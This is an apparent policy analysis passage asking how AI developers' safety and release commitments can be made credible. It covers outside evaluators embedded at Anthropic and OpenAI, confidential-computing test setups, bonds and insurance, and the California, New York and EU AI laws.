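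Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

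The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint delay could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Clearer guidance from regulators would be a more modest step than an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows safety cooperation between competitors or whether such guidance is needed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have an opportunity to provide it, because they are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, as the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) notes. Guidance could make it legally safe to share jailbreaks and test results, but probably not to agree on when to release a model. A law that set the same condition for every developer would require no agreement between them, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for such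 a law.

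## What would make a commitment credible to outsiders?

Until such a law exists, outsiders have to decide for themselves whether to rely on a company's promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and threats, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a promise binds when other people can see whether it has been broken and breaking it would hurt whoever made it. He pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to trust its contracts.

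Let *K* be what a company would lose by keeping its promise, *C* what it would lose if outsiders established that it had broken the promise, and *d* the chance that they would. The company expects to lose less by breaking the promise whenever *d* × *C* is less than *K*. It can also rewrite the promise instead of breaking it, at a loss of *A*. The promise therefore binds only if *d* × *C* and *A* are both larger than *K*.

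This leads to five tests:

1. Can outsiders see what triggers the promise?
2. Does someone other than the company judge whether the trigger has occurred?
3. Does anyone publish the result?
4. Does a breach cost the company more than keeping the promise would?
5. Is the promise hard to amend?

The first three determine *d*, the fourth is about *C*, and the fifth is about *A*. A weakness in one can undo strength in the others. Anthropic's old promise to pause was clear enough for critics to quote back at the company, but *A* was low, and it could drop the promise by publishing a new version of its policy.

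### Can a reader predict what a company will do?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51 percent, so most of them could have promised far more by copying what others already did.

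Stelling and colleagues concluded that the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they had kept their word. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. For major steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones. For example, nobody could have predicted from OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a Critical model that the company would release Astra within a month of its first warning.

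The scores call for some caution because they reflect what a company has written down, not how well it behaves, and because the scoring follows a risk management scheme that one of the paper's contributors had developed. Anthropic's 34 percent also predates the version of its policy that dropped the pause. The widest gap was in governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. The best practices would have earned 75 percent there, but the median was 20 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can't blame this gap on the immaturity of AI science, because banks and airlines worked out how to do audits long ago.

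### METR inside Anthropic

Outside review could raise *d* without changing the law. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he gave them the task of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and called this the key step in making promises about the pace of development verifiable.

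The arrangement began publicly in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether something belongs in a category. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the arrangement by saying that some safety information would help malicious people or competitors, so the company can show it to evaluators but not to the public.

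METR had already started work by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

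The resulting assessment shows what an evaluator inside a company can add. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. People who had read only the public version could not have known how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it was.

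Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's agreement let it disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and they withheld nothing important to the conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text.

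Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. But those examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges argues that METR also has too few staff and is too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Even official examiners can become too sympathetic to a bank. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* that the US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly raised this concern about the FDIC, which doesn't require its case managers to rotate.

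METR has nevertheless shown that it can get a company to change what it publishes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. Gyges is right about authority, though, which matters most for release. METR's autumn assessment was about the speed of research, and Amodei gave METR no say in when the November pause on releases ends. If Anthropic let METR decide whether the misuse classifiers are good enough, and promised to abide by its decision, the same six people would be a much stronger check.

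### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The published terms vary, and two of the agreements are compared below with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

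| Evaluator | Size or length | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Sensitive material in predefined categories | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether conclusions depend on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff that OpenAI won't formally confirm | How redactions or a refusal to confirm limit its conclusions |
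| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment, and it can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. The pilot's restriction on internal models is a serious limit, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released.

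Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

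A dispute over scope began within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described an assessment covering training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that researchers at Nightingale thought the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

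Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the disagreement only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which makes this contractual right more important than it might seem. But Apollo's assessments are mostly about whether models work against their developers. Even if Apollo had full access, its assessments would not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards against misuse justify a release.

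### Trustees and release boards

As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. This lets them replace people who break promises, but only slowly. Some risk reports need their approval, but they have no general veto over releases. The Trust only partly passes the amendment test, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

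An independent release board would make the release decision itself. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board in 2022, though mainly to decide which outside researchers should get access to new models. A board that ruled on public releases would need the test results, the right to question staff and the power to block a release. Its funding would have to come from outside the company whose models it reviews, or from a levy that the company can't withdraw.

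OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest thing to such a board. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. OpenAI can't quietly abandon an agreement with two states, so the committee's power is better protected from amendment than an ordinary policy. But the committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and it has published neither its criteria nor its reasoning about Astra, so outsiders can see little of how it decides.

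### A secret exam for a secret model

Outsiders need test results that the developer couldn't have influenced. But if an evaluator shares its test questions, the developer could train a model on them, and if the developer shares the model's weights, they could be stolen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to avoid both risks. Its partners in the pilot, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark organisation MLCommons, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions without Google seeing the questions or the partners seeing the weights.

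The method relies on confidential computing, which generally works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may report, such as a total score.
2. The program starts in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.
3. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running in the enclave.
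4. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then gives that program the key to the encrypted weights, and the evaluator gives it the key to the encrypted questions.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the program scores the answers.
6. Only the agreed results leave the enclave.

This is an improvement on a promise not to look. It also makes it easier for a government to use classified questions, such as ones about weapons. The partners still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken into supposedly secure enclaves before. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the pilot doesn't yet show that the method works for a long hacking test in which a model uses many tools.

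For a release commitment, the developer would also have to prove that the model it tested is the one it releases. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, and the enclave could check later versions against it. This check would have been useful for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was apparently still changing shortly before launch. A double-blind test makes the judge's evidence more reliable, but someone still has to set the passing score, publish the result and act on it.

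### Bonds, insurance and contracts

An AI company could also raise the cost of a breach by depositing money with a third party and agreeing to forfeit the deposit if it releases a model without meeting a stated condition. American coal companies already have to post a similar bond before they mine, and they get it back after they restore the land.

In the example of the company that promised to pause, pausing cost 10 and breaking the promise cost 4 in reputation, so the bond would have to exceed 6 if everyone were certain to find out about a breach. If there is only an even chance that they will, the expected cost of a breach is half the sum of 4 and the bond, so the bond has to exceed 16. Better evaluators therefore reduce the bond needed, because they make a breach more likely to be discovered.

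A company might accept a bond of 16. If outsiders believed its promise, the company would gain 1 on average, even after allowing for the chance of a pause. If tying up the money costs 5 percent a year, the bond would cost 0.8, leaving a profit of 0.2. The wording is a harder problem, because nobody would know when to pay out a bond that depended on "highly robust safeguards", and the company would have a strong incentive to dispute the phrase in court. No leading developer appears to have posted such a bond.

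An insurer that covered harm to third parties would have its own money at stake when it judged a release. It could charge more for a risky release, or refuse to cover it until the safeguards improved. But insurers set prices from past losses, and for the worst harms there are almost none. The middle half of the forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey put the yearly chance of a very large human-caused outbreak between 0.005 and 1 percent. For a loss of $1 trillion, the fair premium would be anywhere from $50 million to $10 billion a year. That range covers outbreaks from every human cause, so one model's share would still have to be worked out. No private insurer could pay a claim that large. The United States handled a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund, while capping their total liability.

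Contracts are easier to arrange. A large customer or cloud provider could make its payments depend on a developer meeting its release conditions, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. OpenAI and Microsoft did something comparable in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. But the parties can change or waive a contract whenever it suits them both, and a customer that wants the new model as badly as the developer wants to sell it has little reason to enforce conditions that protect other people.

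### What the law requires

Laws are harder for a company to amend than its own commitments, and they can penalise companies for breaking promises that were originally voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They may revise the framework, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

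Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to test this in February 2026 by alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Even under a law that makes promises enforceable, a company is therefore safer making vague promises than clear ones.

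The fine is also small. The framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That fine is a hundredth of the credits Anthropic offered to Project Glasswing's partners. A developer that expected a delay to cost more than the fine would need some other reason to obey.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban, and signed it that December. The law mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Both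 state laws could be short-lived, because the Trump administration wants federal rules to replace state regulation of AI.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. They also promise to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must usually involve independent evaluators.

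Each company still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the public may see only summaries. But the AI Office can demand information and test a model itself, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

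### How voluntary is early access in the United States?

A federal executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to new models. It also gave officials until August to create a classified process for assessing the models' hacking abilities.

Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Within weeks, Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to its models, and OpenAI had accepted government limits on its preview of GPT-5.6. The framework was formally voluntary, and nobody fined a company for refusing to cooperate, but companies felt pressure to comply because they had all seen that a model could be forced offline if officials were unhappy about it.

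There is a good case for state review. Unlike an evaluator, a government can compel a company to hand over evidence and can stop a release. It also has intelligence about foreign attackers that developers lack, and it earns nothing from the launch. It can apply one rule to every company, which removes both the fear of falling behind and the antitrust problem.

None of this requires secret criteria, and secrecy removes much of the benefit. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that the government cited a jailbreaking risk that Anthropic called minimal. Without a published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be, outsiders couldn't judge who was right. A developer can't prepare for a requirement it hasn't seen, and competitors can't tell whether officials are treating everyone alike. Officials could also use secret criteria to punish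 a company for unrelated reasons or to help one with better connections, and the public would find it hard to tell. State review with secret criteria fails the tests of visibility and publication as badly as a company's private decision does.

The government has a legitimate reason to keep a detailed hacking test secret, because it could help attackers. It could still publish the threshold, the deadline for a decision and a short statement of reasons. It would also need enough skilled people to do the work. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the current state of government evaluations "broken" in the title of its article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

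### Which commitment comes closest?

The table applies the five tests to some commitments that already exist.

| Commitment | Visible trigger | Outside judge | Published result | Costly breach | Hard to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause of November 2026 | No | No | Not promised | Reputation only | No |
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Partly | No | Mostly | Reputation, perhaps a small fine | No |
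| Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 | Yes | Yes, anyone with a calendar | Yes | Reputation only | No |
| EU Code: release only if the risks are acceptable | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| California: publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |

California's reporting duty passes the most tests, with four. Anyone can see when a company releases a model and whether a report came with it, the state's attorney general can sue, and the company can't rewrite the statute. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, so a company in Google's position with Gemini 2.5 Pro could not easily delay its report by calling the model a preview. But the duty allows a company to release any model, however dangerous, as long as it publishes the report.

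Of the commitments that could hold a model back because of test results, the one in the EU Code comes closest to being credible. It is the only one in the table that combines an outside judge with a penalty large enough to matter. Its weakness is the trigger, because each company defines acceptable risk for itself and the AI Office has to decide whether that definition is good enough. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so companies don't yet know how strictly it will judge their definitions.
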